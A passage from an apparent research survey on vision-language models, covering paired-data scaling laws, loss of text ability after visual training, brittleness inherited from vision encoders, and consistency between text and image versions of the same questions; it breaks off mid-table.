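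If the conclusion is right, it makes the inheritance prediction more specific. A VLM's mistakes in reasoning about a scene would often come from its language backbone, and training on better text would reduce them. Misread labels and missed objects would more often come from the encoder or the tuning data. However, the experiments trace only the sources of abilities, and the brittleness of an ability can have a different source. For example, a model might learn from text to compare quantities but fail on some charts because its visual tuning data included only one style.

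### Information that needs both modalities

Bender and Koller argued that pictures would help a language model only if they came paired with words. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, measured how much pairing matters for tasks with labelled answers. They kept the amount of each modality fixed and changed only the share that came in pairs. With 64,000 images and 64,000 questions, for example, the share can range from zero to 100 percent, where every image comes with a question. An unpaired example still has the right answer, but a placeholder replaces the missing modality. In the main tests, the model always gets both modalities.

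To interpret the results they used partial information decomposition, which splits what two inputs tell us about an answer into four parts:

total information = R + U1 + U2 + S

R is redundant information, which either input provides on its own. U1 and U2 are the information unique to the first and second inputs, and S is synergy.

Their first setting, Digits, makes these parts easy to see. The model gets a picture of four handwritten digits and a recording of four spoken ones, and must give a four-digit answer. The first digit of the answer appears only in the picture, the second only in the recording, and the third in both. The fourth is the last digit of the sum of two numbers, one in the picture and one in the recording, so neither input alone gives any clue to it. The second setting is VQA, a standard collection of questions about photographs. In the third, NLVR2, the model must decide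 whether a sentence about two photographs is true. Models given only the photographs or only the sentence stayed at chance on NLVR2, so Ma and Narayanan treat all of its information as synergy.

Only paired data reduced the synergistic part of the loss. In Digits, extra unpaired pictures and recordings improved the first three digits when data was scarce, but not the fourth. Pairs also gave models practice with two inputs at once, which accounts for some of their benefit in VQA. A VQA model trained without any pairs got 37 percent right when it received both inputs. The first 4,000 pairs raised this to 42 percent, and full pairing raised it to 49 percent. When the researchers tested Digits with only the relevant input, pairing made no difference to the first two digits.

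Synergy also had a threshold. Accuracy on the fourth digit stayed at chance until the model had enough pairs, whereas ordinary scaling curves start to fall with the first examples. Ma and Narayanan put the minimum for Digits at about 2,900 pairs, provided that the model trains on about 40,000 pairs in total, counting repeats. The median threshold for NLVR2 was 2,552 pairs, and some training runs never rose above chance. VQA had no visible threshold. These numbers depend heavily on the setup, so they are not a reliable guide to how many pairs a large VLM needs. With 32,000 examples of each modality, one network design first rose above chance on the fourth digit at 16,000 pairs, and another only at 32,000.

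The order of the data also mattered. When all the pairs came first, the model learned the fourth digit and later forgot it. When they came last, the synergistic loss fell by only 0.15 nats, compared with 0.60 when pairs were mixed in throughout. Most late-fusion VLMs are trained on pairs last, so if the same thing happened at their scale, starting from an already trained language model would add a weakness.

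Ma and Narayanan built these findings into a new law:

L = E_N + L_R + L_U1 + L_U2 + L_S

E_N combines the first two terms of the Chinchilla formula, because model size stays fixed within each setting. Each of the other terms has its own curve, and L_S depends only on the number of pairs. When fitted to runs in which fewer than half of the examples were paired, the law predicted the loss under full pairing with an average error of 3.2 percent. The best older law, that of Aghajanyan and colleagues with an added term for pairing, had an error of 10.4 percent.

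That comparison somewhat overstates the new law's advantage, because the 3.2 percent error is for the best of its 16 versions. Eight versions leave out the assumption that unpaired examples count for less until there are enough pairs, and their errors ranged from 8.9 to 11.1 percent, about the same as the older law's. When predicting the effect of more data, the version with the 3.2 percent error was off by 4.5 percent and the older law by 5.1 percent. The new law is therefore much better than the older one at predicting the effect of pairing, but only slightly better at predicting the effect of scale.

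The models were also small, with about half a million parameters for Digits, 5.3 million for VQA and 210 million for NLVR2. A VLM with 7 billion parameters is more than 30 times the size of the largest. Ma and Narayanan didn't test generative pretraining, in which a model learns from web pages and captions without labelled answers.

Their breakdown of VQA shows how a model can lower its loss while largely ignoring the picture. A model that knows only how common each answer is has a loss of 4.828 nats. The question alone brings this down to 2.683, and question and picture together bring it down to 2.411. The total improvement of about 2.42 nats divides as follows:

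| Part of the information | Nats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to the question | 1.614 | 67% |
| Redundant | 0.531 | 22% |
| Synergistic | 0.144 | 6% |
| Unique to the image | 0.127 | 5% |

A model can learn the first two parts, which make up 89 percent of the total, from the question alone. It can therefore get most of the training reward without using the photograph. The last 11 percent requires the photograph, and a curve of total loss would barely show whether the model had learned it.

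These shares come from one dataset and one kind of model. An older CLIP encoder had reduced each photograph to a single list of numbers before training began, and a better encoder would probably extract more from the image. VQA also has a reputation for questions whose answers can be guessed from the wording alone. The growing benefit of images in *More Than Seeing* suggests that larger models do learn some of the information found only in the image.

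### Why lower loss need not mean less brittleness

Some evidence suggests that larger VLMs, for which the laws predict lower loss, may also be less brittle, though the laws themselves don't establish this. Among the image classifiers that Taori and colleagues tested, those that did better on the standard photographs generally also did better on new ones. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* found that performance after fine-tuning followed similar laws, though only "in some important cases".

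But average loss can fall even when loss on some items rises. Suppose 1 percent of a test's items are misleading. If a larger model's loss rises by 2 nats on those items and falls by 0.1 nats on the rest, its average loss still falls by about 0.08 nats.

Progress was uneven in some of the experiments above. In Digits, the loss first fell because the models had learned the three easy digits, while accuracy on the fourth was still at chance. Aghajanyan and colleagues describe a model with 2.7 billion parameters whose predictions of speech stopped improving for about 15,000 training steps, even though average loss over all the data typically falls smoothly. Tong and colleagues also tested their models on a collection of notes that resembled the training text less than ordinary web pages did. Every model trained on a multimodal mixture did worse than the text-only model on these notes, including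 the one trained with video, which had matched or beaten it on web text. The differences were small, and unfamiliar text isn't the same as a reworded question, but testing on web text alone would have missed them.

A scaling law for brittleness would need two fits, one on clean inputs and one on altered inputs. With primes marking the constants for altered inputs, the extra loss from the alteration is:

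L′ − L = (E′ − E) + (A′/N^α′ − A/N^α) + (B′/D^β′ − B/D^β)

As the model and its data grow, the second and third brackets shrink towards zero and only E′ − E remains. If that difference is zero, enough scale removes the brittleness. If it is positive, some brittleness remains at any size, and it can even increase with scale as it approaches that difference. Fitting the same pair of curves to VLMs and to text-only models would show whether adding images changes E′ − E. Shukor and colleagues fitted their laws to held-out samples of the same kinds of data they trained on, and Wu and colleagues used the training loss, so neither study gives a value for E′.

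## Models compared with the components they were built from

Many released VLMs have a known backbone that anyone can download, so researchers can give the same test to the finished model and its components. Suitable pairs are less common than this suggests. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) needed a language model's weights from before and after visual training, and only the Qwen-VL, Pixtral and LLaVA families met this requirement. Most of these comparisons measure accuracy on ordinary questions, so they show gains or losses in ability more often than brittleness.

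### Text skills before and after visual training

Zhu and colleagues gave language models, and the multimodal models built on them, the same text-only tests. They compared Qwen2 with Qwen2-VL at two sizes, 7 and 72 billion parameters. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MATH has competition problems. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. HumanEval+ tests whether a model can write short programs. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt works, and Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten does.

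| Test (percent) | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Change | Qwen2-72B | Qwen2-VL-72B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 35.1 | 40.0 | +4.9 | 48.7 | 50.2 | +1.5 |
| GPQA | 13.6 | 10.6 | −3.0 | 10.1 | 9.6 | −0.5 |
| MATH | 60.0 | 49.8 | −10.2 | 70.0 | 64.7 | −5.3 |
| IFEval | 58.2 | 48.6 | −9.6 | 81.4 | 62.9 | −18.5 |
| HumanEval+, Pass@1 | 54.2 | 37.6 | −16.6 | 72.5 | 47.7 | −24.8 |
| HumanEval+, Pass@10 | 93.4 | 92.1 | −1.3 | 93.4 | 96.7 | +3.3 |

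Zhu and colleagues conclude that the damage to reasoning appears to diminish with scale. They suggest that a larger model has spare parameters, which can absorb the changes from visual training. They cite results on GPQA, MATH and Pass@10. The loss on MATH shrank with size, which supports their conclusion, but the losses on IFEval and Pass@1 grew. All three trends hold whether the losses are measured in points, odds or error rates.

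On HumanEval+, Qwen2-VL-72B found a working program within ten attempts for nearly every problem, but a single attempt worked less than half the time. Visual training seems to have preserved the model's ability to solve these problems but made it less reliable. Zhu and colleagues sampled the programs at a setting that makes the choice of each token quite random, and a less random setting might narrow the gap.

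The GPQA row provides almost no evidence about scale. Each question has four options, so guessing should get about 50 of the 198 questions right. The text-only Qwen2-72B got about 20 right, fewer than the 7B model, which it beat easily on MMLU-Pro and MATH. The grading program probably couldn't read the format of many replies. The loss also shrinks by only five questions, from six (3.0 points) to one (0.5 points).

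Zhu and colleagues report a clearer GPQA result for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes sound as well as images. It scored 30.8 percent, compared with 36.4 percent for the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, and both scores are above chance. Its MMLU-Pro score was also lower than the text-only model's, at 47.0 compared with 56.3, so the gain in knowledge from visual training isn't general either.

The Qwen2 comparison is also limited to two sizes and to models from 2024, and it includes no copy of the text-only model given further text training. The text-only model is the finished chat version, and the VLM may not have started from it. If developers gave the VLM its own instruction training, part of the IFEval gap reflects differences in how the two models were instruction-trained. Zhu and colleagues also found that most of the models trained on images or video refused harmful requests less reliably than their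 backbones did.

### Which answers change

Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, extracted the language model from each of six released VLMs and ran it by itself on text. They compared it with a text-only reference model on each of IFEval's 541 prompts. A prompt is "lost" if only the reference model passed it and "gained" if only the VLM's language model did.

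| VLM | Reference model | Both pass | Lost | Gained | Both fail | Net loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-8B | 407 | 43 | 33 | 58 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-8B | 394 | 56 | 27 | 64 | 5.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-7B | 195 | 83 | 40 | 223 | 7.9 |
| InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 294 | 96 | 48 | 103 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-7B | 299 | 91 | 39 | 112 | 9.6 |
| Molmo2-O | Olmo-3-7B | 317 | 126 | 25 | 73 | 18.7 |

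A small net change in score can hide many changes in individual results. InternVL3.5 lost only 1.8 points, but 76 results changed. Qwen2.5-VL failed 203 prompts. Its reference model also failed 112 of these, so the other 91 failures are new. If the two models failed independently, we would expect about 57 shared failures. Their error consistency is 0.46, close to the value in the invented example earlier in this report. More than half of Qwen2.5-VL's failures therefore look inherited, though some of these prompts may be hard for any model of that size.

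In many of the new failures, the model didn't follow instructions about length or format. Among the prompts that Choi and colleagues inspected, one model cut short an essay that was supposed to be 1,200 words, and another wrote "My answer" where the instruction required "My answer is maybe". The losses were largest on four tests where a program checks the reply against strict rules. Scores on knowledge tests held up, and average losses were much smaller on a wider set of tests that included coding, long documents and advanced reasoning. This pattern fits the suspicion about GPQA above. The failures still matter because software that reads a VLM's output is just as strict.

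The size of the loss also depends on the model version and the test settings. Zhu and colleagues measured a drop of 29.6 points on IFEval for a version of LLaVA-OneVision trained on single images, compared with the 7.9 points in the table.

### Images or further training?

Choi and colleagues made two comparisons that partly make up for the lack of a text-only copy. One uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a text-only relative of Qwen2.5-7B. It matched the original on IFEval. On a set of school mathematics problems, it gained 5.5 points while Qwen2.5-VL lost 14.3. On GPQA, it lost 4.0 points while Qwen2.5-VL lost 9.8. The developers didn't match the two models' training, so this only suggests that training on images, or on the text that comes with them, does more harm than further training on text alone.

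For the other comparison, Choi and colleagues trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter model themselves, one on visual data and the other on text instructions. The text-trained copy's IFEval score fell by about 5 points, so text training alone does some damage. But this text was written to teach instruction following, so it can't stand in for the captions and short answers in visual training data.

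They also propose a cause. When a language model processes a token, its attention determines how much it draws on each earlier token. Much of that attention usually goes to a position near the start of the text, called an attention sink, which seems to keep the rest stable. Their measure of its strength is:

S = median of log[a / (1 − a)]

Here a is the share of attention that goes to the sink, and the median is taken over many parts of the network. Qwen3-8B has an S of 2.36, which means a median share of about 91 percent. The median share is about 77 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 56 percent for Olmo-3. Ranking the reference models by S almost reproduces the ranking of IFEval losses in the table. A larger set of 17 pairs shows a similar but weaker relationship.

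S may predict a backbone's susceptibility better than it explains it. In the 3-billion-parameter run, most of the IFEval loss came before the sink weakened, and the score then partly recovered while the sink kept weakening. The backbones with strong sinks also differ from the others in training data and design. Still, susceptibility seems to depend on how developers built the backbone, so it is risky to infer a general effect of scale from two sizes of Qwen2.

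### Remedies and newer models

The simplest remedy is to keep text-only examples in the training data. In *MLAN*, Tu, Ni and colleagues (2025) built VLMs on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They measured text scores after the projector stage, when the scores were still those of the original Llama model, and again after tuning each VLM on 186,000 examples, of which 6, 25 or 75 percent were text only.

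Scores fell most on CosmosQA, a reading test that requires common sense. With 6 percent text in the training mixture, the small model lost 20.2 points and the large one 17.1. With 25 percent, the losses were 8.4 and 12.2, and with 75 percent they were 3.0 and zero. Which model loses more therefore depends on the mixture. Average scores on five visual tests were slightly higher with 75 percent text than with 6, even though the models were trained on far fewer images.

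Tu and colleagues started from backbones without instruction training, which makes their averages harder to interpret. The small model began at chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and rose to 44.7 percent even after training with 6 percent text. Some of the apparent preservation of knowledge is therefore the model learning how to answer questions. The losses on CosmosQA are better evidence of forgetting, because the backbones already did well on it.

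Including text-only data in training doesn't always eliminate the drop in performance on text. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, found that making 17 percent of the training examples text-only reduced the drop on Basque text, but it remained considerable. *LinguDistill* (2026) instead uses the original language model as a teacher during further training, then discards it.

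Developers can also average the parameters of a VLM with those of its original language model, which requires no training. Zhu and colleagues merged Qwen2-7B with three multimodal models built on it. A weighted average restored the IFEval score to 58.1 percent, almost exactly the original, and brought the MATH score to 57.0. The merged model scored 1.3 points lower than Qwen2-VL-7B on a test of college-level questions with images and 1.8 points lower on a video test. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) also found that merging helped small models on a grammar test. But when Choi and colleagues tried seven ways of merging Qwen2.5-VL with its reference model, none recovered the IFEval loss, and most made it substantially worse.

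Another option is to tune fewer layers of the backbone. Palacios and colleagues tuned only 11 of the 32 layers in LLaVA-7B's language model, all near the middle, and kept 98.9 percent of the visual performance of full tuning. Leaving the other layers unchanged should limit forgetting, though the 98.9 percent figure covers only visual tasks.

Newer models show smaller losses on average scores. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the text abilities of a model for text, images, sound and video as "on par" with those of its text-only sibling. The GPQA scores support this, at 69.6 percent against the sibling's 70.4. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the model scored 86.6 percent against 89.3, which means about a quarter more errors. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports that its embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search, score slightly lower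 on text than text-only Qwen3 models of similar size. Neither report isolates the effect of images. On IFEval, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 lost less than their predecessors, but Molmo2-O, also recent, lost the most.

Models that learn from images and text together from the start seem to avoid losing text ability. Wu and colleagues trained pairs of models, one with real images and one with blank images. The two had nearly equal average scores on 15 text tests, at every size and throughout training. The models trained with real images scored higher on coding, general understanding and common sense. The loss of text ability therefore seems to result from adding images late, and developers seem able to reduce it.

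### Vision encoders and the models built on them

*Blinded by Language* found that VLMs did worse than their own vision encoders at recognition, by 10 to 15 percent, but better at counting and relations. Part of the recognition gap may again come from grading, since a VLM has to write out its answer and can lose points for the wrong format.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, traced information about the object in a picture through a vision-language model. They trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to name the object from the model's averaged internal vectors after the encoder, after the projector and at the output of the language model. If the probe succeeds, the vectors at that point contain the object's identity in an easily readable form. They also scored the model's written answer. The table shows the results for three sizes of LLaVA-NEXT, in percent.

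| Task | Size | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Output probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 7B | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Common objects | 13B | 97.3 | 96.2 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Common objects | 34B | 97.4 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Dog breeds | 7B | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Dog breeds | 13B | 90.5 | 86.5 | 37.0 | 36.9 |
| Dog breeds | 34B | 91.0 | 86.9 | 51.3 | 49.4 |

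For dog breeds, nearly all of the loss comes after the projector. A larger language model narrows the gap between the encoder probe and the written answer from 59.4 points to 41.6, and the gap also narrows when measured in odds or error rates. For common objects, it nearly disappears. This is evidence that scaling does not amplify weaknesses, at least when only the language model grows, though the gap for breeds remains very large.

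Chandhok and colleagues blame the training data. Only about 1,100 of the 665,000 examples used to tune LLaVA (0.17 percent) concern dog breeds. They also cite evidence that text-only language models can already tell such fine categories apart, which suggests that the missing part is the link between what the encoder detects and what the backbone learned from text.

The comparison favours the encoder, because its probe was trained on labelled dogs and the VLM answered without that training. The output probe was trained the same way and still did badly, but it reads only the end of the language model. Palacios and colleagues found that information about an object's class is clearest in the middle layers. In multiple-choice tests, the later layers reorganise it around the letter of the answer. Some of the information the output probe misses may therefore still be present in earlier layers.

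Other researchers attribute more of the failures to the earlier stages. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) traced VLMs' visual failures to the CLIP encoder, using pairs of pictures that CLIP treats as similar and another encoder tells apart. Choosing pairs that CLIP confuses makes that conclusion more likely. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) examined the projector and found that it changed 40 to 60 percent of pictures' nearest neighbours, meaning the pictures with the most similar vectors. Models also tended to fail when the relevant part of the picture was hard to reconstruct from the projector's output. The probes detected little of such damage, perhaps because breeds can remain easy to separate even when individual pictures change neighbours.

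Multimodal training can also change the vision encoder. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that LLaVA-OneVision's encoder carried less visual information after this training than before. The language model refined the information it received but still fell short of the original encoder on three of six tasks, all of which involve marking out regions of a picture. This is the visual counterpart of a language model losing text ability. A study that uses only the retrained encoder as its baseline would not detect this loss.

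Spatial relations show the opposite pattern. When LLaVA-1.5-7B had to say whether one object was above, below, left or right of another, its written answers were right 63.0 percent of the time, compared with 50.2 percent for the encoder probe. The 13B version reached 74.0 percent. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found support for the idea that a language model can make up for a weak encoder. They disabled parts of the encoder's processing in three VLMs, and the language models largely recovered the lost performance. But LLaVA-NEXT-7B scored only 37.6 percent on the spatial test, below its own encoder probe. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the smaller share of spatial examples in its training data may be the reason.

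They also disagree with *Blinded by Language* about counting. In their test, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 81.0 percent right and the 13B version got 73.8 percent, compared with about 93 percent for the encoder probes. The test used artificial scenes with one to four objects, and the probes had been trained on such scenes, so it is a poor guide to counting in ordinary photographs. The 13B model was better than the 7B at spatial relations but worse at counting, so a bigger backbone doesn't improve every use of the same visual input.

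If visual information reaches the language model but influences the answer too little, training can target that directly. In *Staying VIGILant*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL to be less confident when its text tokens couldn't draw on the image. This beat a standard training method by 4.1 points at 7B and 5.3 at 72B on a hard test of whether an object is present.

### Brittleness in the encoder and in the answers

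Chandhok and colleagues also altered the pictures, which gives a direct comparison of brittleness between a VLM and its encoder. Here are the losses in accuracy for LLaVA-NEXT, in percentage points:

| Change to the picture | Encoder probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur or snow | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Patches shuffled | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Only edges kept | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Object blacked out, background kept | 13.8 | 26.4 |

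Noise, blur and snow reduce the accuracy of the written answers slightly less than that of the encoder. Chandhok and colleagues warn against reading this as real robustness, because a model that uses less of the visual information, as one that guesses does, has less accuracy to lose. The written answers of BLIP-2, an older VLM, didn't get worse at all, but only 38 percent of them were right before the images were distorted.

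Keeping only the edges of an image removes colour and texture but leaves the shape, which is usually enough for a person to recognise the object. This reduced the performance of the encoder and the full VLM by almost the same amount. Shuffling patches, which breaks up the shape, hurt both much less. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on texture than on shape. The VLM seems to have inherited this weakness from its vision encoder, and the language model neither corrected it nor made it worse.

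The silhouette results look more like amplification. With the object blacked out and only its outline and the background left, the encoder probe's accuracy fell from 77.5 to 63.7 percent, while the accuracy of the VLM's written answers fell from 67.5 to 41.1 percent. The VLM's decline is larger whether measured in percentage points, odds or error rates, and InstructBLIP, another VLM, showed a similar gap. However, blacked-out objects are unusual in photographs, and the probe had the advantage of training on the categories. Repeating the test with larger language models would show whether they close this gap, as they partly did for dog breeds.

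## The same content as text and as an image

Besides comparing a VLM with its components, researchers can give the same VLM the same question once as typed text and once as an image. The VLM can't have inherited a gap in performance between the two from its language backbone, which never took images. The gap must come from the encoder, the projector or the joint training, unless the image version is simply a harder test. If larger models have smaller gaps, that suggests scale is removing a weakness that vision added.

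### Questions turned into pictures

REST is a benchmark that van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Same Content, Different Answers*. It gives a model each question as plain text, as a picture of that text, and in a mixed form with one part typed and the other in a picture. The questions come from MMLU, a school science test called ARC, a set of school mathematics problems, and a new set of linear equations that no model could have seen in training. The researchers told the models to reason step by step. Their main score is:

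consistency = questions with the same answer in all three forms / all questions

To separate misreading from other failures, each model also had to transcribe the picture, and the main results count only questions whose letters and digits it copied perfectly. Consistency across the 15 models ranged from 6.6 percent for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7 percent for GPT-5-mini. Even GPT-5-mini failed, in at least one form, 8.7 percent of the questions it solved in another. Including the misread questions would have changed no model's consistency by more than two points, so misreading explains little of the inconsistency, at least with clean black text on a white background. This check is imperfect because transcribing and solving were separate tasks, and a model might read less carefully when it isn't asked to copy the text.

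A model can score about the same in each form and still answer inconsistently. On the equations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.0 percent with text, 46.0 with the mixed form and 48.7 with pictures. But it gave the same answer in all three forms only 24.7 percent of the time, so it often solved different equations in each form. Some of this inconsistency may have little to do with pictures. REST has only one text version of each question, so it doesn't measure how often a model's answer would change if the text were reworded.

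The table shows three model families that REST tested at two sizes each. The last two columns give the text-image gap in percentage points, and a negative number means the model did better with images.

| Model | Consistency | Gap on MMLU | Gap on equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.9% | 10.8 | 17.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.8% | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| InternVL3-2B | 32.9% | 5.0 | −19.3 |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | −0.1 | 0.6 |
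| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6% | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | −0.2 | 12.0 |

The larger model is more consistent in every family, including DeepSeek-VL2, where consistency rose from 6.6 to 35.9 percent. Part of this gain comes from higher accuracy, because a model that is right more often also gives matching answers more often. Gemma's accuracy gap is better evidence that scale helps, because it shrank on both tests, whether measured in percentage points, odds or error rates.

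In Qwen2.5-VL, by contrast, the larger model had the larger gap on the equations. The 7B model did about equally well with text and pictures, while the 32B model was 12 points worse with pictures. Goyal and Kukreja's Divergence Law predicts this kind of widening, but the scores imply a set of only about 150 equations, so the gap amounts to 18 of them. When the researchers told the 32B model to transcribe the picture before solving, its score with pictures rose from 75.2 to 85.3 percent, close to its 87.2 percent with text. If the gap came from a limit on how much visual detail reaches the language model, a change of instructions wouldn't have removed most of it so easily. The same instruction lowered some other models' scores, and DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost 13.1 points on MMLU.

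A harder version, REST+, comes closer to measuring brittleness. It shows each of 1,085 MMLU questions as a picture in ten styles, with different fonts, resolutions and colours. The best model, InternVL3-14B, was consistent on 72.1 percent of the questions it could transcribe, and GPT-5-mini on 67.6 percent. Some drop from REST was likely, because a model had to give the same answer to more versions of each question. Larger models were again more consistent in all four families. Most models did better when the text was red or yellow than when it was black.

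### Can the models read, or do they stop reasoning?

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of seven models, reports much larger gaps. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.56 percent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark when it received them as text, and 30.71 percent when it received the same words as an image. Its replies averaged 618 characters for text and 32 for images, which leaves room for an answer but hardly any working.

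The evidence suggests that images impair this model's reasoning rather than its reading, although the study's title implies the reverse. Sun and colleagues also had the model transcribe each picture, then gave it the transcript as a new text question. It got 94.77 percent right, slightly more than with the original text. The model could read the problems, but it mostly skipped the working when they came as pictures. InternVL3-8B showed a similar recovery, from 42.53 to 87.87 percent. The gaps in REST may be smaller because the researchers there asked for step-by-step reasoning. Nine of the 15 models they tested lost less than 4 points on a similar set of problems.

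The evidence for a reading problem is an analysis of 4,195 errors, using categories that GPT-5.2 proposed and people reviewed. Calculation errors made up 11.1 percent of the errors on text and 16.7 percent on images, while the share due to missing knowledge hardly changed. Sun and colleagues attribute the extra calculation errors largely to misread digits and symbols. But a model that doesn't write out its working will also make more arithmetic mistakes, however well it reads. The percentages are shares of all errors, so if a model makes twice as many errors on images and the share due to missing knowledge stays the same, it makes twice as many of those errors too.

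Some of the reported scores reflect the prompt more than the model's vision. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 95.07 percent on GSM8K as text and 94.92 percent when the problem and instruction were both in the image, but 4.47 percent when the problem was in the image and the instruction was typed, so poor vision can't explain the drop. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 19.48 percent with plain text, but 84.4 percent on similar problems in REST. Comparing the two model sizes on these scores would measure how each responds to a prompt.

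Training can restore the missing reasoning. Sun and colleagues collected Qwen3-VL-8B's own worked solutions to text problems and trained it to produce them when it saw the same problems as images. Its GSM8K score on images rose from 30.71 to 92.72 percent. For this result they trained only the language model and left the vision encoder unchanged, which is more evidence that the encoder was already delivering readable text. Training only the encoder raised the score to 85.29 percent, so the encoder can adapt too.

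The gain didn't carry over as well to other tests. On MMLU, the text-image gap fell from 7.43 points to 2.79, but accuracy on images rose by only 1.69 points. The rest of the reduction came from a 2.95-point drop in accuracy on text, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that a model has improved.

The image's appearance also matters. A handwriting-style font changed accuracy by up to 47 points, although van Sprang and colleagues found no clear effect of font in their REST+ analysis. The two results may be compatible, because the fonts differed and the REST+ analysis mostly excluded questions that a model couldn't transcribe, which a difficult font would affect most.

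Sun and colleagues suspected that artificial images of text look unlike the models' training data, so they also tested the models on real documents. On questions about scientific articles, GPT-5.2 scored 51.92 percent with text and 77.25 percent with images of the pages, and the other four models also did better with images. But the images covered only the relevant pages, so the comparison may be unfair if the text version included more of each article. On questions about Wikipedia pages, five of six models did worse with screenshots, and GPT-5.2 fell from 97.50 to 71.69 percent. Familiar-looking pages may help, but they don't generally close the gap between images and text.

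### Scenes, icons and newer models

Other researchers draw what the words describe instead of showing the text as an image. *GSM8K-V* (2025) draws school mathematics problems as scenes. Of 24 models, 20 solved more than 90 percent of the problems as text, but their performance fell sharply on the drawings. The drawn version requires more than the written one, because the model has to work out which details matter and how several scenes fit together.

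In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve Visual Math Equations?*, Choudhury, Wang and colleagues test models on equations whose variables are icons of objects, so the model has to count the icons to find the coefficients. Models that did well on written equations failed on these, and counting was the main obstacle even when they recognised the icons. This is a failure of perception, unlike Qwen3-VL-8B's short answers on GSM8K, but a benchmark that reports only the text-image gap would not distinguish the two. In *Do Vision-Language Models Truly Perform Vision Reasoning?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the CrossMath benchmark for controlled comparisons between text and images, and they also conclude that there is a gap in reasoning between the two.

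Newer models have smaller gaps on some tests. *VisTIRA* (2026) compared mathematics problems as text and as images:

| Model | Text | Image | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.19% | 58.77% | 5.42 |
| GPT-5 | 79.94% | 73.94% | 6.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 86.46% | 84.26% | 2.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 90.66% | 89.59% | 1.07 |

The two Qwen3-VL models answered a random subset of 814 problems, and the other two answered the full set of about 5,000. Only the Qwen3-VL pair allows a comparison of sizes within a family, and their gaps differ by about nine problems. Model generation seems to matter more here. Qwen3-VL-2B has a smaller gap than the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a difference *VisTIRA* attributes to better vision encoders and training.

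*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) found performance gaps between text and image inputs in Gemma4-31B-it, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.6-Flash, especially on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. It concludes that scale alone does not eliminate the gap. The results show that large recent models can still have a gap, but they don't isolate the effect of scale, because the three models come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

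### Are text and images stored too far apart?

One proposed explanation is that the network represents the same idea differently in text and in images. If the vectors for the word "dog" and for a photograph of a dog point in very different directions, the network may process them differently and reach different answers.

Van Sprang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 photographs and their one-word labels. They averaged the vectors within each photograph and within each word, then checked how often the word nearest to a photograph was its label. Models that matched more photographs correctly were also more consistent on REST, and the same was true when pictures of the written labels replaced the photographs. This was a correlation across the openly available models, of which REST includes 11, and better models might do well on both measures. The researchers suggest training a model to bring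 its image and text vectors closer together, to see whether its answers become more consistent.

In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) went further by changing the vectors directly. Omni models take sound as well as text and images, and these experiments compared sound with images, not text with images. They tested three models on multiple-choice questions with identical options in both forms.

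They first trained a simple classifier to identify the model's chosen option from its internal vector at the point where it answers. With four options this takes three directions, because only the differences between the options' scores matter. They then searched the rest of the vector space for anything that predicted whether the model would answer differently for sound and for images. Two directions captured most of what they found.

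Those two directions don't represent a constant difference between sound and images, since Cho and Park could predict disagreement about as well after subtracting the average difference. Shifting the vectors along the two directions changed the models' answers no more than shifting them along random ones. Shifting them along the three answer directions did change the answers, and created disagreement when applied to only one form of the question. Applying the same shift to both forms mostly left the answers in agreement.

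A measurable separation between two kinds of input can predict inconsistency without causing it. This weakens the simplest explanation, that text and images are just too far apart. But the experiments don't show where natural disagreements begin, because they looked only at the moment of answering, and the important difference could have arisen much earlier. Changing the part of the vector that encodes the answer would also be expected to change the answer. Finally, results for sound and images may not apply to text.

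### Practice with rendered text

A more mundane explanation is that the models have had little practice. Developers usually train VLMs on typed instructions about pictures, so a picture that is itself the instruction is unfamiliar. Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *See the Text*, tested this with a method called SeeTok, which turns all text input into images. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B further training on about 145,000 instructions, in one run as pictures of text and in another as ordinary text. These are the MMLU scores:

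| Training | Tested on | Score | Change from untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 61.91% | – |
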